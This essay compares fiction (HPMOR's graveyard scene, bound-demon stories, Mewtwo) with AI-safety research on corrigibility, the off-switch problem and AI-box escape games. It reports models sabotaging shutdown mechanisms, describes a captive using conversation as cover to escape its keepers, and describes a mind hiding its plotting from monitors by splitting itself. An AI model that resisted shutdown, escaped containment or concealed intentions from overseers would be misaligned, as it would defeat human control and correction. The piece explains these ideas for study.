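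The reader had noticed a real danger, but the Vow as Harry swears it doesn't have this structure. Suppose Harry can do one of three things. He can go back to school, with a one in a billion chance of ending the world. He can lock up every physicist alive, which lowers the chance to one in ten billion. Or he can open a sealed gate that might lead to a cure for death, with a one in a hundred chance of ending the world. An agent whose only goal was to protect the world would lock up the physicists. Under the Vow, Harry rules out the gate and then does whichever of the others he prefers, so he goes back to school.

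The difference would disappear if "take no chances" meant always choosing the safest act available. Harry would then have to lock up the physicists and look for something even safer. He doesn't have to do this because the Vow never compels him to act.

Chapter 114, which appeared after the reader wrote, mostly counts against the theory. Harry's inner voices do become "a single purpose taking up every fraction of his mind", but this happens when he realises that he can't save everyone, and it partly wears off once the danger has passed, whereas the Vow doesn't. In the meantime he asks Voldemort not to torment his friends and family, and then to treat whole nations kindly. He also withholds information that Voldemort thinks might protect the world, and an agent that cared only about protecting it would have been less stubborn.

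The reader also suggested that HarryPrime might offer to accept further restrictions, which would horrify a normal person but would show Voldemort that he no longer needed to kill HarryPrime. Harry makes no such offer. After he has beaten Voldemort, he considers having him tortured into permanent insanity. Voldemort's spirit could still return, but the objects that anchor his soul would preserve only his ruined mind. Harry decides against it and resolves to do no more harm than he has to. His reasons reflect the old Harry's values, since he is thinking about what people in the distant future would want of him, and perhaps also about a teacher he was fond of.

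Other readers argued about whether the Vow had made a smaller change to Harry's deepest goals. One said it had, if Harry was now bound to protect the planet instead of the people on it. Someone replied that Harry still wanted the same things but couldn't act on all of them. As long as he hadn't noticed the problem, he could tell other people about the Vow, and they might notice it and do something about it. Another reader had thought the Vow would be a perfect way to show the dangers of an unfriendly AI, but concluded that Yudkowsky didn't seem to be going in that direction.

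### How the Vow compares with corrigibility

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong presented the paper *Corrigibility* at a workshop in January 2015. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. The paper lists four requirements. The AI must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

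| What corrigibility requires | What the Vow requires of Harry |
|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist correction and shutdown | Nothing. He may resist capture and death if he thinks this doesn't risk the world |
| Don't manipulate or deceive those responsible | Full honesty with Hermione, but only when he wants to set the Vow aside. He owes Voldemort nothing |
| Repair safety measures, or report that they have broken | Nothing, since the Vow never compels him to act |
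| Keep yourself and whatever you build correctable | He may not build anything that risks the world, but what he builds needn't obey anyone |

The Vow limits outcomes and has a rule about consulting Hermione. Even that rule, the part most like corrigibility, gives her very little power. She can refuse to let Harry out of the Vow, but she can't order him to stop doing something he thinks is safe, and she can't change the terms.

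In one respect the Vow is nearly the opposite of corrigibility. Soares and his colleagues wanted an AI that people could correct because they expected its makers to get its goals wrong at first. Nobody, including Voldemort, can correct the Vow. If "the world" turns out to mean the planet, Harry is still bound by that meaning, unless the mistake is about to end the world and Hermione agrees. Yudkowsky knew the difference, since he had just helped to write the definition. It's also hard to see how a corrigible Harry would have been useful to Voldemort, who was about to kill him.

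The paper then shows why corrigibility is hard to build. Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing its job and none if somebody switches it off first, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will. Its average score would be 7 points. If it can disable the off switch by giving up 1 point, its score would be 9, so it disables the switch.

One possible remedy is to compensate the machine for being switched off. If U<sub>N</sub> is its score for normal work and U<sub>S</sub> its score for shutting down, then whenever someone presses the switch it receives

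U<sub>S</sub> + (expected U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses − expected U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does)

In the example this comes to 0 + (10 − 0), so the machine expects 10 points whether or not anyone presses the switch. Disabling the switch would lose a point and gain nothing, so the machine leaves it alone. Suppose a mouse gnaws through the wire, and mending it would take a tenth of a point off the score. The machine expects 9.9 points if it mends the wire and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the wire broken. It no longer has a reason to avoid being switched off, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and his colleagues left the problem open.

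### What the magic does for Voldemort

Voldemort avoids most of this because the Vow binds Harry to what the participants understand by its words, so he can say "the world" and "destroy" in ordinary English. There is some doubt about the Earth and its people, but nobody worries that Harry will take "the world" to mean a globe in a museum. Soares and his colleagues couldn't assume this kind of understanding. They had to write down a score for every outcome, and the machine would pursue that score whether or not it matched what they meant.

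The Vow is also permanent. A machine clever enough to rewrite its own program might remove a rule that got in its way, so the paper raises concerns about AIs that modify themselves or build successors. Harry can't look for a way to cancel the Vow if doing so would put the world at risk.

The Vow also binds Harry all at once, so he is never half bound and able to see what is happening and try to stop it. If people change an AI's goals gradually, the AI might have both the opportunity and a reason to interfere, since the change will usually look like a loss by its current goals.

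Without the magic, an oath like Harry's would be just a promise, and Voldemort would have to judge whether Harry meant it. Luthor would have the same problem if Superman promised never to hurt anyone.

### Corrigibility since 2015

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed that a machine might accept being switched off if it were unsure what people wanted. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it would do 10 points of damage. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets its owner decide, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't, which is worth 6 points on average. So the robot has a reason to leave her in control of the off switch.

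The robot has less reason to ask its owner as it becomes more confident. Suppose she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, and the robot is 99% sure of its plan. Going ahead is worth 9.8 points and asking her is worth only about 8.9, so it stops asking. This is fine if the robot is right about the odds, but if it has misunderstood what she wants, it stops listening just when she most needs it to listen. The Vow is stricter, because Harry still has to persuade Hermione, however sure he is that he ought to set it aside.

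In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents whose preferences satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing the off switch, or to make them press it, even when the agents have to give something up to do so. He suggested dropping one of the conditions, so that the agent has no preference between being switched off earlier and later and never gives anything up to change the time.

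Max Harms, a researcher at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a more radical answer in 2024. His *Corrigibility as Singular Target* argued that developers should stop trying to combine corrigibility with other goals. A machine that has the goals of curing cancer and accepting correction has a reason to evade correction whenever this would help it cure cancer. If its only goal is to let particular people understand, correct and control it, the conflict disappears. It might still cure cancer, but it would do so because those people had asked it to. Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible machine would tend to become more corrigible, since it would try to help people find and fix its remaining flaws.

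The main objection is that this may not work for a machine that is only nearly corrigible. Training is imprecise, and it might produce a machine that wants something close to corrigibility, such as its operators' approval. That machine would help them fix any fault they could see but would prefer that they not find the others. Experiments could partly settle whether such a machine would correct itself or get worse, but people may not be able to run them safely on a machine much cleverer than they are.

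A perfectly corrigible machine is only as good as the people who control it. If Harry had been corrigible towards Voldemort, he would have explained everything he knew about physics and then offered no resistance. The story's happy ending depends on his refusal. Harms's proposal would require great care about who controls the machine.

Anthropic looked for a middle way in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including people's ability to correct it or shut it down. It doesn't ask for blind obedience, and Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would. Under those rules Harry could have refused to tell Voldemort any secrets, though he would have had to decide whether Voldemort counted as legitimate oversight.

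*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Palisade Research, 2025) reported that several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when instructed not to interfere, and in the worst case the rate of sabotage reached 97%. Two Google DeepMind researchers had argued that summer, in response to Palisade's earlier results, that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. The resistance vanished in the models they tested when they told the models plainly that shutdown came first. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which greatly reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model.

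## The captive who is allowed to speak

Until Harry is dead, Voldemort also has to keep him from getting away. The graveyard has no walls, so he makes a kind of box out of magic and armed followers. His precautions come roughly in this order:

1. He takes everything Harry was wearing or carrying except the wand. This removes any hidden weapons and the Time-Turner, a device that could send Harry back a few hours to arrange his own rescue.
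2. He puts wards around the graveyard, which seem to stop anyone from using a Time-Turner there.
3. He makes Harry swear the Vow, in case Harry survives.
4. He offers his followers a reward for naming any trick he has missed, since he may have blind spots.
5. He has 36 Death Eaters aim at Harry with different kinds of spell ready, so that a defence against one kind won't stop the rest.
6. He orders them to fire if Harry raises his wand, which would let him aim a spell, or says anything in a human language, which rules out spoken incantations. The Death Eaters don't understand Parseltongue, so Harry can't bargain with them either.
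7. He stays in the air behind them with a gun. His magic and Harry's react violently when they touch, so he avoids casting spells on Harry himself, and a bullet isn't magic.
8. He gives Harry one minute to start talking, which leaves little time to plan, and threatens to torture Harry's family and friends.

The obvious gap in Voldemort's precautions is that he lets Harry keep his wand after the Vow. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion 41*, readers argued about whether such a careful villain would make this mistake. One defended him by pointing out that only a few minutes pass between the Vow and the escape. Another defence was that disarming a child would have looked weak in front of the Death Eaters, but Voldemort had already shown them his caution by giving long instructions about which spells to have ready, even though Harry was eleven and naked. More likely, he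 thinks the wand is harmless because, as far as he knows, Harry would have to raise it or say an incantation to do anything dangerous, and the Death Eaters would kill him for either.

Voldemort leaves the other gap on purpose, by letting Harry exchange secrets for lives. An earlier prophecy said that Harry would have a power the Dark Lord didn't know. Voldemort has seen Harry do things he can't do himself to Dementors, the soul-eating creatures that guard the wizards' prison. He can't find such a power by searching his own memory, so he has to ask Harry.

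It's doubtful that the secrets are worth the delay by Voldemort's own standards. He plans to live forever and study science himself, so he could discover most of what Harry knows a few centuries later. But Harry says in Parseltongue, and so must believe, that Voldemort is unlikely to work out some of the secrets for a very long time, if ever.

### The exam

Yudkowsky's exam gave readers 60 hours to find a way for Harry to escape, and chapter 114 was due ten hours after the deadline. If any reader submitted a workable answer, everyone would get the full ending instead of a shorter, sadder one.

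Harry only had to avoid immediate death, not defeat Voldemort. Yudkowsky forbade rescue and new powers. He also ruled out having a future Harry travel back in time to save the present one, because if Harry couldn't reach the Time-Turner without that help, there would be no future Harry to give it.

Within those limits, Harry could think of anything a reader could explain, so persuading Voldemort "to let him out of the box" counted only if the reader knew what Harry should say. Vinge's Principle also applied to Yudkowsky, who couldn't write an argument cleverer than any he or his readers could think of.

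They had 60 hours, which is 3,600 times as long as the minute Voldemort gives Harry. A machine that thought 3,600 times as fast as a person could do 60 hours of thinking in that minute, so the exam fairly imitated one advantage a captive superintelligence might have.

Yudkowsky suggested that people work alone, for the fun of it. Some readers refused because they cared more about getting the longer ending than a good mark. One pointed to the Polymath Project, in which 27 people solved a difficult mathematical problem by writing 800 comments over 37 days. On LessWrong, readers posted their plans for others to attack and wrote the objections they expected Voldemort to raise.

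### The AI-box games

The phrase about the box refers to a game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. People kept telling him that they could box a superintelligence and refuse to release it, so he offered to play the AI and try to persuade them to let it out.

The two players talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum. He played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both men let the AI out.

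After the second game, Yudkowsky published rules for anyone who wanted to try it. The person playing the AI couldn't offer real money or make real threats, though the imaginary AI could promise or threaten anything. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that he released the AI didn't count, because he had to let it out voluntarily. The gatekeeper could be as stubborn or illogical as he liked, but he had to keep talking, and he couldn't destroy the AI before the time was up.

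The rules also forbade either player to reveal the conversation unless both agreed. Yudkowsky didn't want onlookers to read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. He has never released the transcripts, and has said only that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way". So readers taking the exam had to give the kind of explanation that he had refused to give for thirteen years. One of them wondered whether the ending would reveal how he had won, but it didn't.

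Yudkowsky later played three more games after people, mostly out of curiosity, offered him stakes of up to thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky's three wins out of five are impressive for a man with no superhuman abilities, but they are weak evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would give in. He chose his first two opponents because they believed in boxing and couldn't imagine that anyone would persuade them. People that confident may have thought less about how to resist. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Hal Finney, a reader, suggested that strangers question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to show how firmly he meant to refuse. That would have made a win more convincing without revealing the argument.

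Other people have played since, with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and thought that getting out was much easier than most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper gave in. But *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes two hours and twenty minutes with a bureaucratic gatekeeper, who said that the law forbade one test and that he would have to check the next suggestion with a colleague.

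That AI lost, but it got access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and it got some nanobots released. A real superintelligence would hardly have needed the gatekeeper after that. Yudkowsky deliberately wrote the rules so that such gains don't count, because he was testing whether words alone could change someone's mind.

### What readers proposed

Yudkowsky had used his games as an example of the motto "Shut up and do the impossible!", and he made it the title of chapter 114. Many readers expected the answer to be something Harry said.

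In one plan, Harry agrees that he must die but tells Voldemort that killing him now would be a waste. Harry knows a form of the Patronus Charm, the usual defence against Dementors, that destroys them instead of driving them off. He offers to go to the wizards' prison and spend his life and magic destroying every Dementor there, since they would otherwise hunt Voldemort forever. A reader who liked the plan pointed out that Voldemort could still refuse and shoot Harry. But the reader also thought that people who looked for an argument that would convince anybody misunderstood the AI-box game, because the player has to find a weakness in the particular person he is talking to, such as Voldemort's terror of death.

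Another reader suggested that Harry exploit Voldemort's caution. Harry could say that his death might in some unknown way disturb the horcruxes, the objects that anchor Voldemort's soul, and that neither of them knew enough to put the chance below 5%. Voldemort had once lost his body to a spell he hadn't tested, so he might want to run some experiments before killing Harry. Harry only needed to avoid immediate death, so a week's delay would pass the exam.

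One reader refused to help. He thought the Vow had turned Harry into something that would destroy the world while trying to protect it, and he asked Yudkowsky for permission to kill Harry before Harry could speak. Nobody else took the warning seriously, and the reader thanked Yudkowsky for showing him what it was like to be a Friendly AI researcher.

Other plans relied on Harry's wand, and at least one was very close to the real answer. HPMOR opens with a few mysterious lines about a tiny fragment of silver in the moonlight, falling black robes and a lot of blood. A reader who remembered them guessed that Harry would make an extremely thin blade and cut everyone down.

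### How Harry escapes

Transfiguration is magic that turns one thing into another, and Harry can do it silently. Ordinary wizards can only transform whole objects, because they think of an object as a single thing. Harry has learned to transform part of an object by thinking of it as physics describes it, with no real boundary between one part and the next. He can therefore change a speck of wood at the tip of his own wand without raising it or speaking.

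While Harry talks, he stretches the speck into a thread of spider silk too fine for anyone to notice. He makes a cubic millimetre at a time, enough for about ten centimetres of thread. He loops the thread around every Death Eater's neck and joins the loops to a small circle in the middle. Then he turns the silk into carbon nanotubes, which are thinner and stronger than steel wire. In *Chapter 28* of HPMOR, he had drawn their structure for Hermione and asked her to help him make some. He runs two more threads to Voldemort's wrists. When he shrinks the circle, all the loops tighten at once, killing the 36 Death Eaters and cutting off Voldemort's hands. He then knocks Voldemort out with a stunning spell that turns in mid-air to follow him.

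Voldemort taught Harry for most of a year but knows nothing about this ability. One reader in LessWrong's thread on the chapter credited Dumbledore for making sure that Harry kept it secret.

Harry's conversation with Voldemort matters mostly because it takes time. Harry does reveal one real secret. Dementors behave as people expect them to, so when Harry tells Voldemort that they will hunt him, Voldemort expects it, and that may make it true. Voldemort works this out, is pleased, and lets Harry choose one person to save. Harry chooses himself, and Voldemort withdraws the offer.

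Harry never persuades Voldemort, his gatekeeper, to release him, so he would have lost under the rules of the AI-box game. The scene therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that a clever enough mind could talk its way out, but it does support the more ordinary worry that a captive may use a conversation as cover for something else.

### Whether Harry had it easier than an AI

The reader who thought the Vow had turned Harry into HarryPrime also argued that Harry's problem was easier than the AI-box game, because he couldn't lie in Parseltongue. In the game, as Yudkowsky points out in his rules, the gatekeeper can't know whether an honest AI is being honest. If the AI says it has a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper may suspect a trick, but Voldemort has to accept that Harry at least believes what he says. The reader added that Harry had a wand, knew his captor well and had just sworn an oath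 that Voldemort had designed to make him less dangerous.

Harry is worse off in other ways. An AI in the game is safe for two hours, while Voldemort can kill Harry in the middle of a sentence. Yudkowsky has described a harder version of the game that is closer to Harry's situation. The gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any time and plans to do so immediately, so the AI can be sure of getting only one sentence across. Yudkowsky hadn't played this version, but thought he would have a decent chance against somebody who believed in AI boxing.

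Being unable to lie also helps Harry less than it seems to, because his plan depends on hiding something. He hides it by choosing which truths to tell. Voldemort notices that he is stalling and asks whether he has some purpose besides delaying his death. When Harry doesn't answer, Voldemort asks again, with threats, and Harry orders him to lower the gun. An order can't be a lie, because it isn't true or false. Then Harry makes his true claim about the explosion, and Voldemort argues about its size while the threads close around his followers' necks.

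Readers had looked for gaps of this kind during the exam. One suggested that Harry say, "If you kill me, the world will end." In formal logic, that sentence is true whenever the world is going to end anyway, as it eventually must, so Harry might be able to say it in Parseltongue. Someone replied that Voldemort would ask how, and that a vague answer would get Harry shot. This seems right, and it suggests that anyone questioning a captive who can't lie should ask for details and end the conversation if the captive won't give them. Voldemort's mistake is to keep talking after Harry has refused to answer the most important question.

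### Complaints about the ending

Many readers felt that Harry won too easily. One in the LessWrong thread doubted that he could loop threads around 36 necks perfectly on his first attempt, in the dark and in fear of his life. He may also not have had enough time. If each Death Eater needs two metres of thread, Harry has to make 72 metres, or 720 cubic millimetres. In the text, each cubic millimetre takes a fraction of a second. At a tenth of a second each, the job takes 72 seconds, but at half a second it takes six minutes, which is probably longer than the conversation.

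Another complaint was that the exam was unfair. Harry has lived with magic for a year, has read the textbooks and knows how fast he can work, while readers had to guess from the details in the story whether a plan was possible. Some readers still found the answer. A listener on the HPMOR Podcast site said he had found it alone within half an hour, but he had spent years thinking about how to fight with partial Transfiguration.

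A different reader thought the scene gave a false picture of how people solve hard problems. He preferred the end of the video game *Veil of Darkness*, in which an ordinary man has to kill an ancient vampire. The man takes the box where the vampire keeps stolen sunlight, nails the vampire's coffin shut, puts on garlic, and eats a mushroom that blinds him so that the vampire can't control his mind. He wins because he has prepared for everything the vampire might do. The reader said people could apply this lesson in their own lives, unlike the lesson of the exam.

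Somebody answered that this wouldn't work in rational fiction, where the vampire is also intelligent. He has had centuries to think about garlic and coffins, so he would have hidden the coffin or bought several. An enemy who has prepared for every threat he could foresee will most likely lose to one he couldn't, even if that makes a less satisfying story.

Both have a point. Voldemort couldn't plausibly lose to anything he knew about, so the answer had to be a surprise. But the story had been preparing that answer for more than eighty chapters, and showing Harry practising it more during that time would have made the first objection much weaker.

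Yudkowsky came to agree with some of the criticism. On a podcast in 2020, he called the climax probably the story's largest literary flaw. Harry solves it by cleverly combining facts from earlier chapters, and Yudkowsky thought a puzzle like this wasn't an adequate climax for everything the book had been about. By the time he saw the problem, he couldn't change the solution because he had been hinting at it since the opening lines.

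### Checking a box for holes

Voldemort blocks nearly every way out he can think of, but he still loses because Harry needs only one. The one Harry finds depends on an ability Voldemort has never heard of, so Voldemort could not have known how many there were to block.

Voldemort does ask the Death Eaters for help, but they are terrified of him, have about a minute to think and know no physics. Yudkowsky's readers had 60 hours and knew things that Voldemort didn't, and some of them found the flaw in his precautions. People who build a real box could ask knowledgeable outsiders to attack it before putting anything dangerous inside. The outsiders might still miss something that a superintelligence would see, but they would at least catch a mistake like leaving Harry his wand.

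Voldemort would have won if he had taken the wand after the Vow or shot Harry without asking any questions, so the scene doesn't show that every box must fail. His box fails because he wants to use Harry as well as hold him, and because he leaves Harry a tool he wrongly thinks is harmless. AI developers have similar reasons to take risks, since a model that can't run programs or look anything up is much less useful. In 2026, AI agents left the environments where their developers were testing them.

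Harry faces the same problem a few minutes later, when Voldemort is unconscious. Killing him would only free his spirit to find another body, and no ordinary prison would hold him. Harry erases most of Voldemort's memories and turns him into a small jewel, which Harry wears on a ring. He gives up the chance to question Voldemort, who knew more about magic than almost anyone alive.

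## Bound demons, wish-granting devices and captive monsters

The graveyard scene combines an oath, a captive and an interrogation, so readers can disagree about which part failed. Some simpler stories and thought experiments contain little more than a servant and an order, and the trouble starts when the servant carries out the order.

### Demons that obey exact contracts

In March 2015, soon after the exam, Yudkowsky posted an idea for another fantasy story on r/HPMOR, the book's forum on Reddit. Someone copied it to LessWrong for discussion under the title *precisely bound demons and their behavior*. Yudkowsky wanted help working out the story's world but didn't promise to write anything set in it.

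In this world, perhaps one person in ten thousand can summon a demon every so often and give it any command. Demons are malevolent and interpret each command in the most damaging way, so decent summoners mostly leave them alone. An industrial revolution begins when people discover that a demon apparently can't misinterpret a mathematically precise and complete command. Summoners then use demons to push railway engines. Yudkowsky later added that pulling a train is about the limit of a demon's strength.

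Yudkowsky's sample contract requires a demon to accelerate a vehicle in an exact direction for an exact time. At any moment the demon must apply the same acceleration to every particle in the vehicle, and it must have no other effect on the material universe. Yudkowsky suspected that readers could find flaws in the contract, and he noticed himself that it doesn't define the vehicle. He suggested having the demon push a sphere attached to the engine.

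A commenter used Einstein's theory of relativity to find another gap in the contract. Two lightning strikes that are simultaneous for someone standing beside a railway line aren't simultaneous for someone rushing past. The contract requires the demon to push all the particles at the same time but doesn't specify whose clock to use. The demon can therefore obey from one observer's point of view while, for the passengers, the front of the engine starts moving before the back. The commenter thought this would tear the vehicle apart.

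Whichever viewpoint the demon chooses, the front and back of a twenty-metre engine can start at most about 67 billionths of a second apart on a trackside clock. If the push brings the engine to 30 metres per second, the front gains a harmless two thousandths of a millimetre on the back. The demon can do much more damage if it also measures the acceleration from its chosen viewpoint. A push that looks gentle from something travelling at nearly the speed of light can, for the people on board, be violent enough to wreck the engine. A demon that can only just pull a train couldn't push that hard, so Yudkowsky's later rule probably saves the passengers. Still, the contract looked exact but didn't specify a viewpoint, which most people wouldn't think to include.

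The last clause has a simpler problem, which is that no demon can move a train and have no other effect, because a moving train pushes air aside and heats the rails. The summoner therefore has to list the effects he will allow, and a malicious demon can use any of them to do harm. Even a perfect description of how to push the engine doesn't tell the demon to stop for a child on the line.

Another commenter suggested using the demons' malice. If a demon has to answer truthfully, people could ask which of two policies it would prefer them to adopt, then adopt the other. Someone objected that there are ten thousand bad solutions for every four good ones, so ruling out one bad one hardly helps. But people could keep asking, working through a list of 10,004 policies two at a time and crossing out whichever the demon preferred. After 10,003 questions, they would be left with the policy it liked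 least.

That would be very useful, but somebody has to put a good policy on the list first. It also works only because the demon hates people and therefore knows what is bad for them. An optimizer indifferent to people would rank policies by how well they served its own goal, so doing the opposite of what it wanted wouldn't reliably help anybody.

### How the demon world ends

A contract can also tell a demon to act on the result of a calculation, and nobody has found a limit on how large the calculation can be. Summoners use this to investigate mathematical questions and to keep steerable aeroplanes in the air. Later they publish designs for simple neural networks, so that a demon can recognise a face without anyone having to trust its judgement. The world ends shortly afterwards, when somebody tells a demon to act like AIXI-tl.

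AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky (2015) compared it to the perfect rolling sphere in physics, which is unrealistic but helps people understand more complicated cases. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could run and gives more weight to shorter ones. An explanation that takes n bits to write down starts with a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>, so one that is ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI discards the explanations that its observations contradict, uses the rest to predict the result of each possible action, and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

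AIXI would need infinite computing power. AIXI-tl considers only programs of limited length and running time, so it needs an enormous but finite amount, which a demon can supply. AIXI-tl receives its reward as a signal through a particular channel, and it does whatever will keep that signal high. The demon isn't strong enough to wreck the planet directly, so AIXI-tl has it build tiny machines that copy themselves.

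The demon never disobeys its contract, and its malice contributes almost nothing to the disaster. Yudkowsky specifies that demons do less harm when told to do as they like than when given the worst possible commands. A kind demon that carried out the same contract would also have ended the world.

Yudkowsky's heroes keep reliving the period before the disaster in a time loop. After failing to prevent it in ordinary ways, they decide that only a demon running a benevolent superintelligence could stop every reckless summoner, but they don't know how to write that contract. They can't even specify an agent that wants to press a button and then switch itself off, and that won't, for example, build other agents to make sure it stays off.

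Asking for help tends to make things worse, because when they ask other researchers about a safe version of AIXI-tl, somebody summons the ordinary version. So they try to conquer the world to get enough time for research, and the public takes them for supervillains. Their position is much like Luthor's, except that they have watched the world end repeatedly and don't have to guess the odds.

Yudkowsky wrote that his characters would win if a reader produced a workable specification, and that he could probably arrange a million-dollar prize if this started to look possible. One commenter on LessWrong called the setting "a pretty transparent metaphor for Friendly AI". Another began to say the same, then corrected himself and said it actually was a story about Friendly AI. The correction seems right, because AIXI-tl is a real AI design that appears under its own name, and the demon is really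 the computer that runs it.

The first commenter didn't expect the crowd to solve the problem. He argued that crowds are good at producing a huge number of guesses, which helps only if someone could find the answer largely by luck, other people would recognise it, and it is easy to test. The puzzle in the graveyard met those conditions, but he thought research on Friendly AI probably met none of them. The time loop removes part of this difficulty for the characters, since they can try a contract, see the world end and start again.

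### A device that grants wishes

Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that a wish can go wrong without any malice. He imagined the Outcome Pump, a mindless device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner chooses heads and tosses a coin, he will see heads.

The owner can also give outcomes different chances of causing a reset. Suppose heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1%. Heads then survives one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. In general, the chance of seeing an outcome is proportional to

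(its ordinary chance) × (1 − its chance of causing a reset)

An owner who wants as much of something as possible can make resets less likely as the amount increases.

In Yudkowsky's example, the owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is trapped inside. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so he gives it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body far from the centre of the building.

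Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that without the Pump, there are a thousand equally likely futures. His mother stays inside in 969 of them, someone carries her out in 30, and the gas main explodes in one. The owner has set the Pump to favour distance very strongly:

| What happens | Futures out of 1,000 | Share that the Pump doesn't reset | Chance with the Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
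| She stays inside | 969 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| Someone carries her out | 30 | 1 in a million | 2.9% |
| The gas main explodes | 1 | 1 in a thousand | 97% |

If the owner had asked only for her to be outside, all 31 futures in which she leaves the building would have counted equally, and someone would have carried her out in 30 of them. Readers have made roughly this objection. A device that keeps trying until a given outcome occurs will usually produce it in the most ordinary way, so much of the danger comes from asking for her to be as far from the building as possible.

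Asking only for the owner's mother to be outside isn't safe either. When he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck, which also puts her outside. The objection is less reassuring for ambitious wishes. Firefighters rescue people every day, but there may be no ordinary way to end ageing.

The Pump has a safety feature, the Emergency Regret Button. The device almost always resets any future in which the owner presses it, which is supposed to rule out results that he would hate. After the explosion he reaches for the button, but a burning beam crushes him. The designers assumed that an owner who didn't press the button must be satisfied, but he might also have died before he could press it. The machine in the corrigibility paper would spend resources to disable its off switch, and the Pump similarly prevents its button from being pressed by killing the owner.

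The owner could keep adding conditions that forbid falls, collapsing walls and waiting until someone carries out his mother's body after the fire. Yudkowsky argues that the list would have no obvious end, because the owner rejects blowing up the building when he imagines it and sees that his mother would die, rather than by consulting a stored rule. He also cares about her health and whether the rescue traumatises her, and he would rather the family dog survived. He can't know in advance which of these things will matter, so Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

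People overlook terrible solutions partly because they would never consider using them. Yudkowsky gives an example from biology, where one theory predicted that natural selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals ate each other's young instead.

Yudkowsky's conclusion seems too strong for ordinary helpers. The owner could safely ask a firefighter to rescue his mother even if they disagreed about religion and politics, because they share enough other values and the firefighter would consider only a few familiar plans. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by putting genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent in a separate category. The more plans a helper can consider and carry out, the more of the owner's values it needs to share.

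In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were using the essay as evidence that he had expected a superintelligence not to understand human values. He wrote that the example wasn't literally about an AI. His point was that human values contain a lot of information, and that somebody would have to get a superintelligence to care about what people value. It could understand those values without caring about them, just as a con man can understand that his victim wants to keep her savings and take them anyway.

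### Mewtwo and its keepers

*Pokemon: The Origin of Species*, by Damon Sasha (writing as Daystar Eld), is a rational retelling of the Pokémon games, in which people catch wild creatures in small balls and train them to fight. In an introduction on BookWyrm, Sasha says that HPMOR was the main inspiration and that most pokemon in his version are about as intelligent as animals.

Mewtwo is far more intelligent than its creators. According to TV Tropes' *Pokemon* entry, they gave it a debilitating illness to keep it under control. Giovanni, the crime boss responsible, fears what Mewtwo will do if it finds out, and he rehearses a confession in front of a simulation.

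He has good reason to worry, because this kind of control weakens with time. Even if Mewtwo had only a 2% chance of learning the truth each month, it would have about a 70% chance of learning it within five years. The illness that restrained it would then give it a motive for revenge. Luthor ran the same risk when he arranged Martha Kent's death.

Mewtwo has been deceiving its keepers too. Some of the people who study it are psychics who might read its thoughts, so it has split its mind into parts called tulpas. Each tulpa holds some of Mewtwo's power in reserve. They watch through Mewtwo's eyes and nudge it towards behaviour that will win its captors' trust, but its surface mind doesn't know they exist 99% of the time. They rejoin it only in brief moments of privacy.

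If someone asked Mewtwo whether it was plotting anything, it could sincerely say no. Harry can't do that in Parseltongue, because he knows about his own plan and has to avoid the question. Even a psychic who read every thought in Mewtwo's surface mind would find nothing wrong. Anyone who hopes to check an AI by examining its internal activity would likewise need to examine more than the part that answers questions.

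Mewtwo then has the same trouble with its own creations. The first three tulpas make a fourth. Two of them merge with it willingly, and it absorbs the other by force. Mewtwo panics and merges with the fourth to stop it from taking over. The fourth had briefly considered taking over, but it lets Mewtwo absorb it. Despite its great intelligence, Mewtwo fails to make a mind it can trust.

Mewtwo's situation closely resembles the problem of a captive superintelligence, but as with Wales's Superman, "applicability" is a better word for the resemblance than "allegory". AI is already a subject in the story, where a scientist called Bill supports research into psychic powers partly because artificial telepathy might make advanced AI safer. Sasha therefore had no need to disguise the subject, and he isn't known to have said that Mewtwo represents an AI.

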